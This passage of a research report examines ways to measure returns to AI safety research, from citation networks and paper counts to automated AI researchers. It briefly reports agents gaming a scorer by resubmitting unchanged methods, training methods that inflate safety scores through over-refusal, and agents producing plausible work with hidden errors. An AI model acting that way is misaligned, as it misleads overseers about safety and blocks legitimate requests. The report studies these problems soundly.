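These cases make the method credible for single claims, but they are few, and they don't show how often modularity falls without any agreement. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats a lack of citations as disagreement and every citation as positive, so two camps that constantly cite each other to disagree could look united. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the communities, and that sorting citations into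 positive and negative would bring back the expert judgement they wanted to avoid.

High modularity can reflect specialisation rather than disagreement. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, found that modularity rose overall between 1988 and 2008 but fell sharply when the journals began labelling articles by discipline. The labels are unlikely to have made scientists suddenly agree. Results also depend on the choice of settings. In *Exposure States, Environmental Fate, and Functional Effects of Microplastics in Soil*, 90 runs on one network of cited works produced between 2 and 17 communities.

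Computing one modularity score for all of AI safety would be a mistake. Interpretability and governance researchers would form separate communities simply because they do different work. Evans and colleagues note that Shwed and Bearman did not intend the method for whole disciplines, where some harmless disagreement is normal. The method would better suit a narrow claim, such as that training a model on human ratings makes it more likely to deceive people.

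### Concentration of vocabulary

Evans and colleagues designed their own measures for whole disciplines. They reasoned that researchers who share a paradigm use the same words for its central ideas. Their first score, consensus, measures how far a discipline concentrates its writing on a few words:

consensus = 1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is one word's share of the text, the sum runs over every different word, and V is the number of different words. H is the entropy, which is highest when authors use all words equally often. If a text uses four different words equally often, consensus is 0. If one of them makes up 70 percent of the text and the other three make up 10 percent each, consensus is 0.32.

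Two more scores, rapid discovery and stability, compare the text of one three-year period with the next. Rapid discovery is high when many words appear or disappear, however rarely authors use them. Stability is high when the most frequent words stay the same. Suppose authors use four words 10, 5, 1 and 1 times. In the next period they use the first two equally often and replace the others with two new words, each used once. Half the vocabulary has changed, so rapid discovery is 0.5, but stability is 0.98. A discipline with a paradigm should score high on both, because its core stays the same while researchers keep trying new ideas around it.

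The team tested the scores on the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from 1991 to 2011 in eight disciplines. As a group, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three, and the order of disciplines by consensus matched their usual ranking from hard to soft. Unexpectedly, chemistry scored higher than physics on rapid discovery, and sociology and political science scored higher on it than economics and psychology.

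Sample size may explain a good deal of this. The physics text was about 22 times as long as the political science text. Word frequencies vary less by chance in a longer text, which raises stability. A longer text also contains more rare words, which tends to raise log V faster than H and so raises the consensus score. Except for biology, the eight disciplines rank in the same order by total text length as by stability. Short texts also miss many rare words that authors still use, which could have inflated rapid discovery in sociology and political science. The team found similar results with broader samples, but the problem remains unless those samples are equally long.

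The number of AI safety papers has grown so fast that measured consensus and stability could rise every year even if nobody's views changed. To avoid this distortion, an analyst would have to draw equally long samples from each year and each comparison field.

Equal samples would still leave two difficulties. First, researchers' vocabulary probably became more alike when they switched to studying language models, whether or not they agreed on anything. Second, a word can have several meanings. Evans and colleagues give the example of "culture", which means different things to biologists and sociologists. They argue that neighbouring words usually reveal the difference, and they got nearly the same results when they counted pairs of adjacent words. But people who disagree about what "alignment" requires may use much the same words around it.

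The study also compares disciplines that were already well established, so it doesn't test whether the scores rise when a field acquires its first paradigm. Calculating the scores for a field before and after a known founding achievement would show much better what they can reveal about alignment.

### Shared standards of proof

Kuhn's paradigms include standards for judging solutions as well as a choice of problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026 by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, argues that alignment needs stricter standards than most AI research. Capability researchers have to show that a system can do something, and may report its average performance, while alignment researchers have to show that it will not do something dangerous, even rarely and under pressure.

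Navaie's pilot covers ten alignment papers and checks each for five practices.

| Practice | Papers with it | 95 percent confidence interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the study's standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
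| Meets the study's standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

The intervals are wide, and Navaie judged all the papers alone, so nobody has checked whether a second reader would agree. He calls the results indicative and plans a larger study in which two people will judge each paper.

All four papers on robustness or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) reported worst-case tests. None of the other six, which were about interpretability or training models with human feedback, reported any. Separate standards for each subagenda would produce this pattern, but it also follows partly from the topics, since red-teaming consists of adversarial testing. The nine papers that discussed their limitations had to meet only a lenient criterion. A separate audit of eight papers in the same study looked for more structured records of uncertainty and found almost none.

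The pilot is some evidence that good practice is uneven, but it is little evidence of whether researchers agree, because it records what authors did and not what they think others should do. Researchers might all want independent checks but lack the money or time to do them. They might also all consider such checks unnecessary, which would be a shared standard, though a poor one. To tell these apart, someone could ask several alignment researchers separately whether the evidence in the same paper supports its main claim. Applying Navaie's five tests to ordinary machine learning papers from the same years would also help, since the same gaps may be just as common there.

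## Outside causes of growth in AI safety research

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers had a new kind of system to study, and the numbers of safety papers and safety researchers both rose. Neither increase necessarily means that safety research became more productive. An outside cause that changes an indicator without changing the returns to research is a confounder, and AI safety has at least seven plausible ones.

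### How each cause affects the indicators

| Outside cause | Papers and citations | People | Networks, wording and problem lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and open-weight models, which anyone can download and study | More papers on language models, citing one another | Newcomers from other parts of machine learning | Shared models bring shared terms |
| Growth of machine learning | More papers on every topic | More potential recruits | More co-authors per person |
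| Philanthropic and government funding | More papers after a year or more | More posts and trainees | Funded problems move up the lists |
| Hiring by AI companies | Fewer papers if results stay private | Higher head counts, fewer university mentors | Longer author lists |
| Public attention after incidents | Commentary first, experiments later | More applicants | Problems in the news move up the lists |
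| Relabelling of existing work | More papers without more research | More nominal safety researchers | More references to other fields |
| AI-assisted writing | More papers per author | No direct effect | More uniform wording |

Some outside causes increase the number of published papers, and others reduce it. The news site Semafor reported that large technology companies were publishing fewer papers after ChatGPT's release and keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. If these companies also hire more safety researchers, research effort rises while the paper count falls.

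A collaboration network in AI safety that grows denser may only be following wider trends in AI research, so it should be compared with networks in other AI fields, just as paper counts should. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports that between 2000 and 2024, collaboration became more complex and knowledge spread faster in all five subfields it covers. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) reports more collaboration on language models in particular, though not in every discipline.

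Public attention is harder to date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives 362 AI incidents for 2025 in one public database, which had recorded fewer than 100 a year until 2022. But the database relies on media reports, so its count partly reflects attention. In a company survey in the same report, the share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, although the affected ones reported more incidents each. Research also takes time to reach conferences. NeurIPS takes submissions in May, so research prompted by incidents later in 2026 will first appear at conferences in 2027.

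AI-assisted writing could raise paper counts by helping authors who write in a second language. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) found that English improved significantly after ChatGPT's release among authors from the Latin and Ural-Altaic language groups, but not among those from the Germanic group. If better English helps papers pass review, more will be published without any increase in research. This would affect every topic, so it would raise safety's share of papers only if safety authors benefited more than others.

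### The part that came from larger conferences

Between 2019 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 9 to 744, or 83-fold. All accepted papers rose 4.5-fold and safety's share of them 18-fold. The number of safety papers is the number of accepted papers multiplied by the share, so the two factors multiply to give the total. Logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum:

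ln 83 ≈ ln 4.5 + ln 18, or 4.4 ≈ 1.5 + 2.9

On this scale, the conferences' own growth accounted for 1.5 of the 4.4, or about a third. The starting year hardly changes this share, even though there were only nine safety papers in 2019. It is 33 percent if the calculation starts in 2022 and 31 percent if it starts in 2023.

Without logarithms, there is no single way to divide the extra papers between conference growth and safety's rising share. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, the larger conferences of 2025 would have accepted about 41 safety papers. If the share had risen but the conferences had stayed at their 2019 size, they would have accepted about 164. Most of the 744 papers therefore depend on both changes together.

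Safety papers made up only 8 percent of the additional acceptances, so safety researchers contributed little to the conferences' growth. The conferences' acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30 percent, so submissions must have risen too, and the conferences did not obviously lower their standards to grow.

The one-third figure is closer to a minimum for outside causes than an estimate of their total effect, because ChatGPT, new funding or relabelling could also have raised safety's share of AI research. Broader definitions of safety give a larger figure. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* reports that safety research grew 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, while all AI research grew 121 percent. By the same calculation, 56 percent of safety's growth came from the growth of AI research as a whole.

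Those figures also show safety research growing faster than AI research as a whole before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Safety's average share stayed near 2 percent in successive editions of the data, but a six-year average can obscure a rise during those years. In the same period, computer vision research grew by 121 percent and robotics research by 54 percent.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

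In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text (16 percent) had such a link. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold and the number of unlinked papers about 200-fold, so unlinked papers made up roughly 85 percent of the increase.

The nine papers from 2019 are a poor baseline, since sampling error alone would allow a true share from 27 to 81 percent. But even 27 percent is well above the 2026 share of 16 percent. The search relied on a fixed list of organisations and missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent.

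The size of the fall is less certain. Over all eight years, about 600 of about 2,300 papers had a verified link, which implies that a third of the papers from 2019–2025 had one. A fall from a third to 16 percent in a single year would be abrupt, so the yearly figures may use a stricter test. A stricter test can lower the count considerably. Google DeepMind, for example, led 42 safety papers but had authors on 107.

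Growth among outsiders could mean that safety now has problems clear enough for people to work on without a job or mentor in a safety organisation. That would be good evidence that the field had passed its threshold, because newcomers in the pre-threshold phase lack such a starting point. The growth could also mean that outsiders are doing work they would have done anyway, which they or the people counting papers now call safety. Semafor describes how the meaning of AI safety widened from existential risks to include problems such as bias, which some people in the field criticised and others welcomed. Under the wider meaning, the same paper on bias can count as safety research when it previously would not have.

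Silva found that safety became more central to the papers as their number grew. This is some evidence against the most superficial kind of relabelling, in which authors merely add a sentence about safety to ordinary papers, because that would have made safety a side issue in a growing share of them. However, the label for how central safety is to a paper is fairly noisy. Agreement with a second language model had a kappa of only 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), although a human reader sided with Silva's model in 29 of 34 disagreements.

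Other results fit the relabelling view better. In Silva's data, 37 percent of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind. Many of these could be interpretability papers by people who are curious about how models work. Relabelled work like this may still be useful for safety, but if it would have existed anyway, it shouldn't count as a response to anything the safety field did.

Comparing outside authors' first safety papers with their earlier work could help decide between the two readings. If the methods and references are nearly the same, they have probably relabelled their research. If they changed their questions and relied on earlier safety results, the field has attracted them. Counting rules can also help. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* requires safety to be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end is not enough for an article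 to count.

### Fairness and explainability as comparison topics

Comparing AI safety with another topic in research on AI's risks can help to remove the effects of causes common to all such research. In the usual method, called difference-in-differences, analysts measure how much each topic changed and attribute the difference to whatever affected only one of them. This works only if both topics would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

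Two datasets allow such a comparison between 2020 and 2025. Silva used language models to judge the content of each paper at ten conferences. Stanford HAI searched for keywords in papers at six conferences. Its 2020 figures are in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and its 2025 figures are in the next edition.

| Source | Topic | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
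| Silva | AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold |
| Stanford HAI | Security and safety | 168 | 641 | 3.8-fold |
| Stanford HAI | Fairness and bias | 98 | 462 | 4.7-fold |
| Stanford HAI | Transparency and explainability | 134 | 405 | 3.0-fold |
| Stanford HAI | Privacy and data governance | 124 | 248 | 2.0-fold |

The total number of accepted papers grew 2.9-fold at both the ten conferences and the six. In Silva's data, that accounts for 29 percent of the growth in safety research on a logarithmic scale. Ethics research grew slightly faster than the conferences, and the same extra growth in safety research would account for another 8 percent. The remaining 63 percent is specific to safety.

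In Stanford HAI's figures, AI safety research grew more slowly than fairness research and only a little faster than explainability research. Using fairness as the comparison topic would therefore suggest that nothing unusual had happened to safety research.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each count includes. Stanford HAI found about five times as many safety papers in 2020 as Silva did, at fewer conferences, so its category must contain much older work, probably on security and robustness. By 2025 it found only half as many as Silva. Interpretability makes up about a third of Silva's safety papers, and many of those would fall under explainability in Stanford HAI's scheme. Explainability is therefore a poor topic to compare with safety, because it includes some of the same research.

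The keyword counts also show implausible changes. Between 2023 and 2024, the combined share of papers on these topics fell from 13.8 to 9.0 percent at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4 to 8.2 percent at ICML. The two conferences cover much the same research, so the keyword search probably caused much of the difference. Silva's data are a better guide to research on advanced AI, although they can't show whether safety research in the wider sense grew unusually fast.

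Ethics is not an ideal comparison topic either, because ChatGPT affected it too. *Whose fairness?* (2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias by hand. General fairness research and work on language models drove yearly output from 53 papers in 2021 to 145 in 2023, while research on fairness in medicine held steady. Medical fairness might be a better comparison topic. However, the rise began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so something else, perhaps earlier language models, must have started it.

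Researchers can also move between the topics. Suppose safety and ethics each have 100 papers, and ChatGPT leads researchers to write 50 additional safety papers and to write another 20 on safety instead of ethics. Safety then has 170 papers and ethics 80, and the gap of 90 overstates the 50 additional papers by 40.

Comparing safety's share of language model papers across years would be more useful than comparing safety with ethics. Suppose language models were the subject of 5 percent of accepted papers in one year and 50 percent a few years later, and that 12 percent of language model papers were about safety in both years. Safety's share of all papers would rise from 0.6 to 6 percent, although researchers who study language models had become no more interested in safety. Anyone with the titles and abstracts could check how much of the real increase came from growth in language model research.

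### Timing around ChatGPT's release

Another approach is to extend the trend from before a shock and see whether later data depart from it. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) extends the 2018–2021 trend in the number of co-authors credited with each research task past 2022 and tests the later figures against it. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compares trends in the wording of abstracts before and after ChatGPT, using 638,937 records. Because 63 percent of the records are about AI, it analyses each field separately to keep the AI records from determining the result.

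The table below shows the same calculation for safety papers, which fits a trend to safety's share of papers at the three conferences from 2019 to 2022, extends that trend, and multiplies each year's projected share by the number of papers the conferences accepted that year.

| Year | Actual safety papers | Expected if the share rose in a straight line | Expected if the share rose by a constant percentage |
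|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 74 | 90 |
| 2024 | 370 | 117 | 165 |
| 2025 | 744 | 183 | 309 |

The trend is rough because it is based on four early years with few papers, but the actual numbers for 2024 and 2025 are more than double either forecast. The delay is also consistent with ChatGPT contributing to the growth. Authors submitted their ICLR 2023 papers before ChatGPT's release, so 2024 was the first year all three conferences could include research that responded to it.

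ChatGPT is only one possible cause of the break. Meta released the open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023, and governments held the first international summit on AI safety that November. Any of the three could have led to papers in 2024, and yearly data are too coarse to separate their effects. Growth had also begun earlier. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of the rise in safety papers since 2016 to the spread of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI systems.

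### Funding that reached only some agendas

Funding changes can be more informative than ChatGPT's release because they often affect some subagendas and not others. Suppose a funder starts a large programme in scalable oversight but none in interpretability. Oversight papers then rise from 20 to 60 a year, and interpretability papers from 40 to 80. ChatGPT, larger conferences and AI-assisted writing affected both subagendas. Interpretability papers doubled without a programme, which suggests that oversight papers would also have doubled, to 40. The programme would then account for the other 20.

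This estimate is too high if the funder chose oversight because it was already about to grow. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would largely avoid this problem, since the two groups should be of similar quality. It would also show what the extra money bought, which is closer to a marginal return than any chart of total papers.

Philanthropy alone is unlikely to explain most of the growth at conferences. Open Philanthropy, the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers. The next, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Acknowledgements can omit money that reaches authors indirectly, such as through a training programme, but they would have to omit most philanthropic funding for philanthropy to be the main cause. A single funder's decisions could still matter a great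 deal to subagendas that depend on it.

### When an outside cause moves the curve

Better AI models can change what a given amount of safety research achieves, whereas relabelling only distorts an indicator. For example, researchers could not test methods for detecting deception on models that were too weak to deceive anyone. Research on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities was almost absent from the three conferences in their early years but has since produced 142 papers. If new models made such research possible, they are a cause of higher returns, and removing their effect as noise would hide an increase that funders need to know about.

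The earlier formula for S-shaped returns, V = L·E² / (K² + E²), can represent this kind of change. Better models might reduce K, the effort needed to reach half the possible value, by making experiments easier. They might also raise the ceiling L by opening up problems that nobody could study before, or raise K because more capable systems are harder to make safe. The table shows how each change would affect a field that keeps its effort at 1.

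| Situation | Total value | Marginal return | Effort at the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (K = 2, L = 1) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| Experiments become easier (K = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| New problems open up (L = 2) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Systems become harder to make safe (K = 4) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 2.31 |

When experiments become easier, the marginal return rises from 0.32 to 0.50, but the field also moves from just before its inflection point to well past it. An additional researcher then contributes more than before, but each one after that contributes less than the last. The marginal return could therefore have risen after ChatGPT even if the field has started to saturate. If the ceiling rises instead, the marginal return doubles and the field stays just before its inflection point.

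Harder systems have the opposite effect. Total value falls from 0.20 to 0.06 even though research continues, because methods developed for weaker models no longer achieve as much. This leaves the field further from its inflection point. Paper counts would not reflect this drop, and might even rise as researchers hurried to replace methods that had stopped working.

The source of the change also affects when to spend money. If returns rise because AI companies release better models, and not because of earlier safety research, a funder gains something by waiting. Waiting is also risky, because the same models may become dangerous before the research is done.

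Repeating old research with new models would help separate these effects. A team could rerun a 2021 safety experiment on a current model and record how much work it takes and whether the original method still succeeds. If the work takes half as long and the method still succeeds, better models have made that research easier. If the method fails, part of the field's earlier progress has been lost.

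## Research output for each unit of effort

The most direct evidence about returns is a record of how much progress research made and how much effort it took. This is also the hardest evidence to get, because someone has to measure progress in a unit that keeps its meaning for years and count all the effort behind it. Nobody has such records for AI safety, but economists have compiled them for a few technologies, and their work shows what a safety version would need.

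### Research productivity in chip design

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied areas in which progress has a clear unit, such as chip density. They define

research productivity = yearly growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

The 2017 working-paper version calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, rather than by counting people. If such a worker earns $100,000 a year, a billion dollars counts as 10,000 researchers, even if part of it paid for equipment.

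Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, which is growth of about 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms. By the 2010s, maintaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, an average decline of 6.8 percent a year.

This looks like a field deep in its saturating phase only if progress is measured in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects that chip density had doubled 25 times, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first.

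| | First doubling | Latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers needed (early 1970s = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Yearly growth per unit of researchers | 35% | 1.9% |
| Density added (first doubling = 1) | 1 | 32 million |
| Density added per unit of researchers | 1 | 1.8 million |

Researchers became 18 times less productive on the measure in the second row, but almost two million times more productive on the measure in the last row. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

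Research productivity, measured as output's growth rate divided by the number of researchers, can't show where a field is on its returns curve. Suppose total output is V = E^r, where E is all the effort so far and r is the returns elasticity. If S researchers work this year, effort grows by the fraction S/E and output by about r × S/E. Dividing by S gives a research productivity of r/E. This falls as effort accumulates whatever the value of r, even when r is above one and marginal returns are rising.

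An analyst has to estimate r to learn about the phase. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year and research effort by 6.8 percent, so r is about 5 if cumulative effort grew as fast as yearly effort. Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns also rose steeply if density is what people value.

### Estimating returns for AI software

AI software is a closer comparison for safety research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how many times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is the same r. Software doubles when it does the same work with half the computing power, or gains an equally valuable new ability. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. If r is 1.4, it takes about 1.6 times as much, and if r is 0.7, about 2.7 times.

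The estimate needs measures of output and effort. For output, Forethought uses the computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Language models became twice as efficient to train about every 8 months and twice as efficient to run about every 4, so Forethought uses a doubling time of 6 months for both. For effort, it relies on work by the research group Epoch AI, which counted researchers in each field. Epoch's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

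Forethought then adjusts for gains that these figures miss. Improvements after a model's initial training might double r, and new abilities might double it again. Forethought's best guess for AI software is an r of roughly 1 to 4. The adjustments are judgements, and together they could affect the estimate more than the measurements do.

The main uncertainty is whether researchers caused the progress. Computing power grew throughout the period, which let people run more experiments. Suppose researchers' cumulative effort doubled three times while software doubled six times. That gives an r of 2, but if the extra computing power caused half of the software doublings, the researchers' own r was only 1. Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a future in which hardware stops growing. So even in a field with good measurements of output, it is unclear whether returns to research effort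 alone are more or less than proportional.

### What could count as output in safety

The easiest output to measure is how often a model fails a fixed test. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) uses this measure to judge an AI agent that retrains other models to remove faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Whether returns appear to fall depends on the unit of measurement, as it does for chips. Cutting a failure rate from 20 to 10 percent and cutting it from 2 to 1 percent both halve the rate, but the first removes ten percentage points and the second removes one. If each halving took the same effort, an analyst who counted percentage points would report rapidly falling returns, while one who counted halvings would report constant returns. Measured progress on a fixed test also ends once models stop failing it, even if the underlying problem remains.

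Another possible measure is the time from discovering a failure to mitigating it. An analyst would record when researchers first demonstrated the failure, when independent testers found that it occurred below an agreed rate, and how many hours of work came in between. The record must include unfixed failures, because recent failures will nearly always look quick to fix if the analyst counts only the fixed ones. For example, if researchers discover ten failures in 2025 and fix three within a year, the average repair time for those three is under a year, even though the other seven remain unfixed.

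A third option is to count the safety methods that developers use in deployed models. This count is a closer measure of value, because developers have to spend money and effort to use a method. But companies don't publish everything they use, and they may adopt a method because it makes a product more pleasant rather than because it prevents serious harm.

Success in the laboratory is also a poor proxy for adoption. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. One method closed 78 percent of the gap on small models. When the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training, it improved results by half a point, too little to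 distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to get useful judgements out of the larger model, so the method might still work there.

### Safety tests that track general capability

Scores on safety tests can rise without any safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues took many models, combined each one's results on capability tests into a single score, and compared that score with its results on safety tests. Many safety scores, including those on popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, were strongly correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training, but others, such as those on some tests of bias, were not. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

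Counting gains that would have happened without safety research would badly distort an estimate of its returns. Suppose the average score on a safety test rises from 50 to 80 over three generations of models, but would have risen to 74 without any safety work. Safety researchers then produced 6 points of improvement, not 30. The models in the 2024 study are now old, so its correlations may no longer hold, but anyone using a safety score to measure output still has to subtract the gains that would have happened anyway.

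Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing one model before and after a safety intervention. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measure the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Both scores come from the same starting model, so general progress in AI can't explain the gain. Scores still aren't comparable across years, because next year's models will start from a different level.

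Their experiments show two other ways that a method can produce misleading gains. First, it can make the model refuse more requests. On two tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules), methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 and 95 percent of the gap, while methods that did not closed 29 and 43 percent. Second, a method can fit a single test. One method closed 71 percent of the gap on a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes, but it closed 2 percent on a related test and made the model worse on another.

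### Automated researchers and human ideas

Chen and colleagues studied ten model failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each failure, five AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests with questions the agent had not seen. The scoring used a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. The program also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

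For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team also paid 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, although the paper's appendix gives 82 percent for the agents' best method.

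This is good evidence that agents can find methods that work on these tests, but weak evidence that they are better researchers than the humans. The humans could not run experiments or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved general ability, but the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that helps on four of five tests can still score zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

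In the study by Wen and colleagues, people could experiment too. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23 percent of the gap, while nine agents closed 97 percent within five days. Letting people experiment made the comparison fairer, but the agents could invent methods while the people were adjusting existing ones. A proper comparison would give experienced researchers the same computers, time and freedom as the agents.

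### Output with more time, agents and computing power

The best data on how output changes with effort come from two longer runs by Chen and colleagues. In each run, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model much larger than those in the main study. The scores below reflect how much of the gap the best acceptable method had closed, with a deduction for failures it did not reduce.

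| Time | Model with 32 billion parameters | Model with 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

Progress slowed in both runs. For the larger model, the score rose by about 4.5 points per doubling between the second hour and the end of the first day, by about 12 points per doubling over the next two days, and then not at all. Neither run shows the steady gain per doubling that logarithmic returns would produce, but two noisy runs can't establish the shape of a curve.

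A record of the best result so far tends to flatten even when every attempt is as promising as the last, so the flattening doesn't show that the agents had run out of good ideas. If each attempt received a random score from 0 to 100, the best of 9 would average 90 and the best of 99 would average 99, so the last 90 attempts would add only 9 points. In the larger model, the best of 227 attempts came with 112 still to go. If all attempts had been equally promising, the best would have come that early or earlier about half the time.

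Returns also depend on which output one measures. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different places in the agents' ranking and tested them with Petri, an automated audit that holds long adversarial conversations with a model. Moving from the worst method to a middling one greatly improved the audit result, but moving from there to the best improved it only slightly for prompt injection and not at all for deception. The tests may be a poor guide beyond a certain point, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. The team also notes that returns might be logarithmic, which would look flat on a chart with a linear scale.

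In one set of runs on sycophancy, a new kind of method helped more than extra attempts did. When the agents could train the model only by having it imitate example answers, they tried more methods than in any other run in the set but closed only 4.5 percent of the gap. They closed 18.7 percent when they could also train the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4 percent with no restrictions. Each figure comes from a single run, but differences this large suggest that one approach can be exhausted while the problem still has plenty of room for progress.

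Neither study varied only the number of agents. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's results, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than this, so the drop does not establish that sharing results makes each agent more productive.

Larger teams of agents may mostly duplicate work. Wen and colleagues found that agents converged on a few ideas unless each started from a different direction, which also led to faster and better results. Chen and colleagues saw no such benefit on jailbreaks, where agents that started from five different human ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 methods. Researchers could measure the returns to adding agents by running teams of 1, 5 and 25 on the same problem several times, then repeating the experiment with different amounts of computing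 power.

### Effort when AI systems do research

Head count is a poor measure of research effort when researchers use AI agents. If ten people produce 10 results one year and 30 the next with the help of agents, output per person triples. But if the agents cost as much as hiring another twenty people, output per dollar stays the same.

Counting each agent as a person would be no better, because agents cost much less per hour. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour on each agent's use of its model. The $4 excludes the computing used to train and test the methods. Wen and colleagues included computing and put the total at about $22 per agent-hour.

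Spending is therefore a better measure of effort. The economist Benjamin Jones uses it in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which models research as a set of tasks done by people and machines. In this model, progress per dollar depends on how many tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. A small improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress in proportion to their share of spending. If machines account for 20 percent of the budget, making them 1 percent better speeds up progress by only 0.2 percent.

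In the model's strictest case, extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another. If machines did half of the tasks perfectly and at no cost, the whole budget could go to the other half, so progress would only double in speed. Wen and colleagues think that the bottleneck in alignment is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good tests. If so, the marginal return on designing tests could rise while the return on proposing training methods falls.

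Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort because the price of AI labour changes. If agents become cheaper each year, output per dollar can rise even though each hour of agent work achieves less. A useful record would list human hours, agent hours and computing power separately, and include checks on the agents' results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

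### Problems that nobody can score

The automated researchers worked on failures that people had already noticed, defined and built public tests for. They also had a substantial literature to draw on. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, which built on a published one. The results therefore give some evidence about returns late in the work on a problem, but very little about returns earlier, when researchers are still trying to understand what the problem is.

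The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, while the version on Anthropic's research blog is titled more broadly, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI system works for days, because each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes.

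*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious difficulty. Some important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, such as judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. Agents could produce convincing work on these questions with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers at least know when agents fail to find a solution, but with hidden errors they may believe that an unsafe system is safe, and a chart of research output would show rapid progress.

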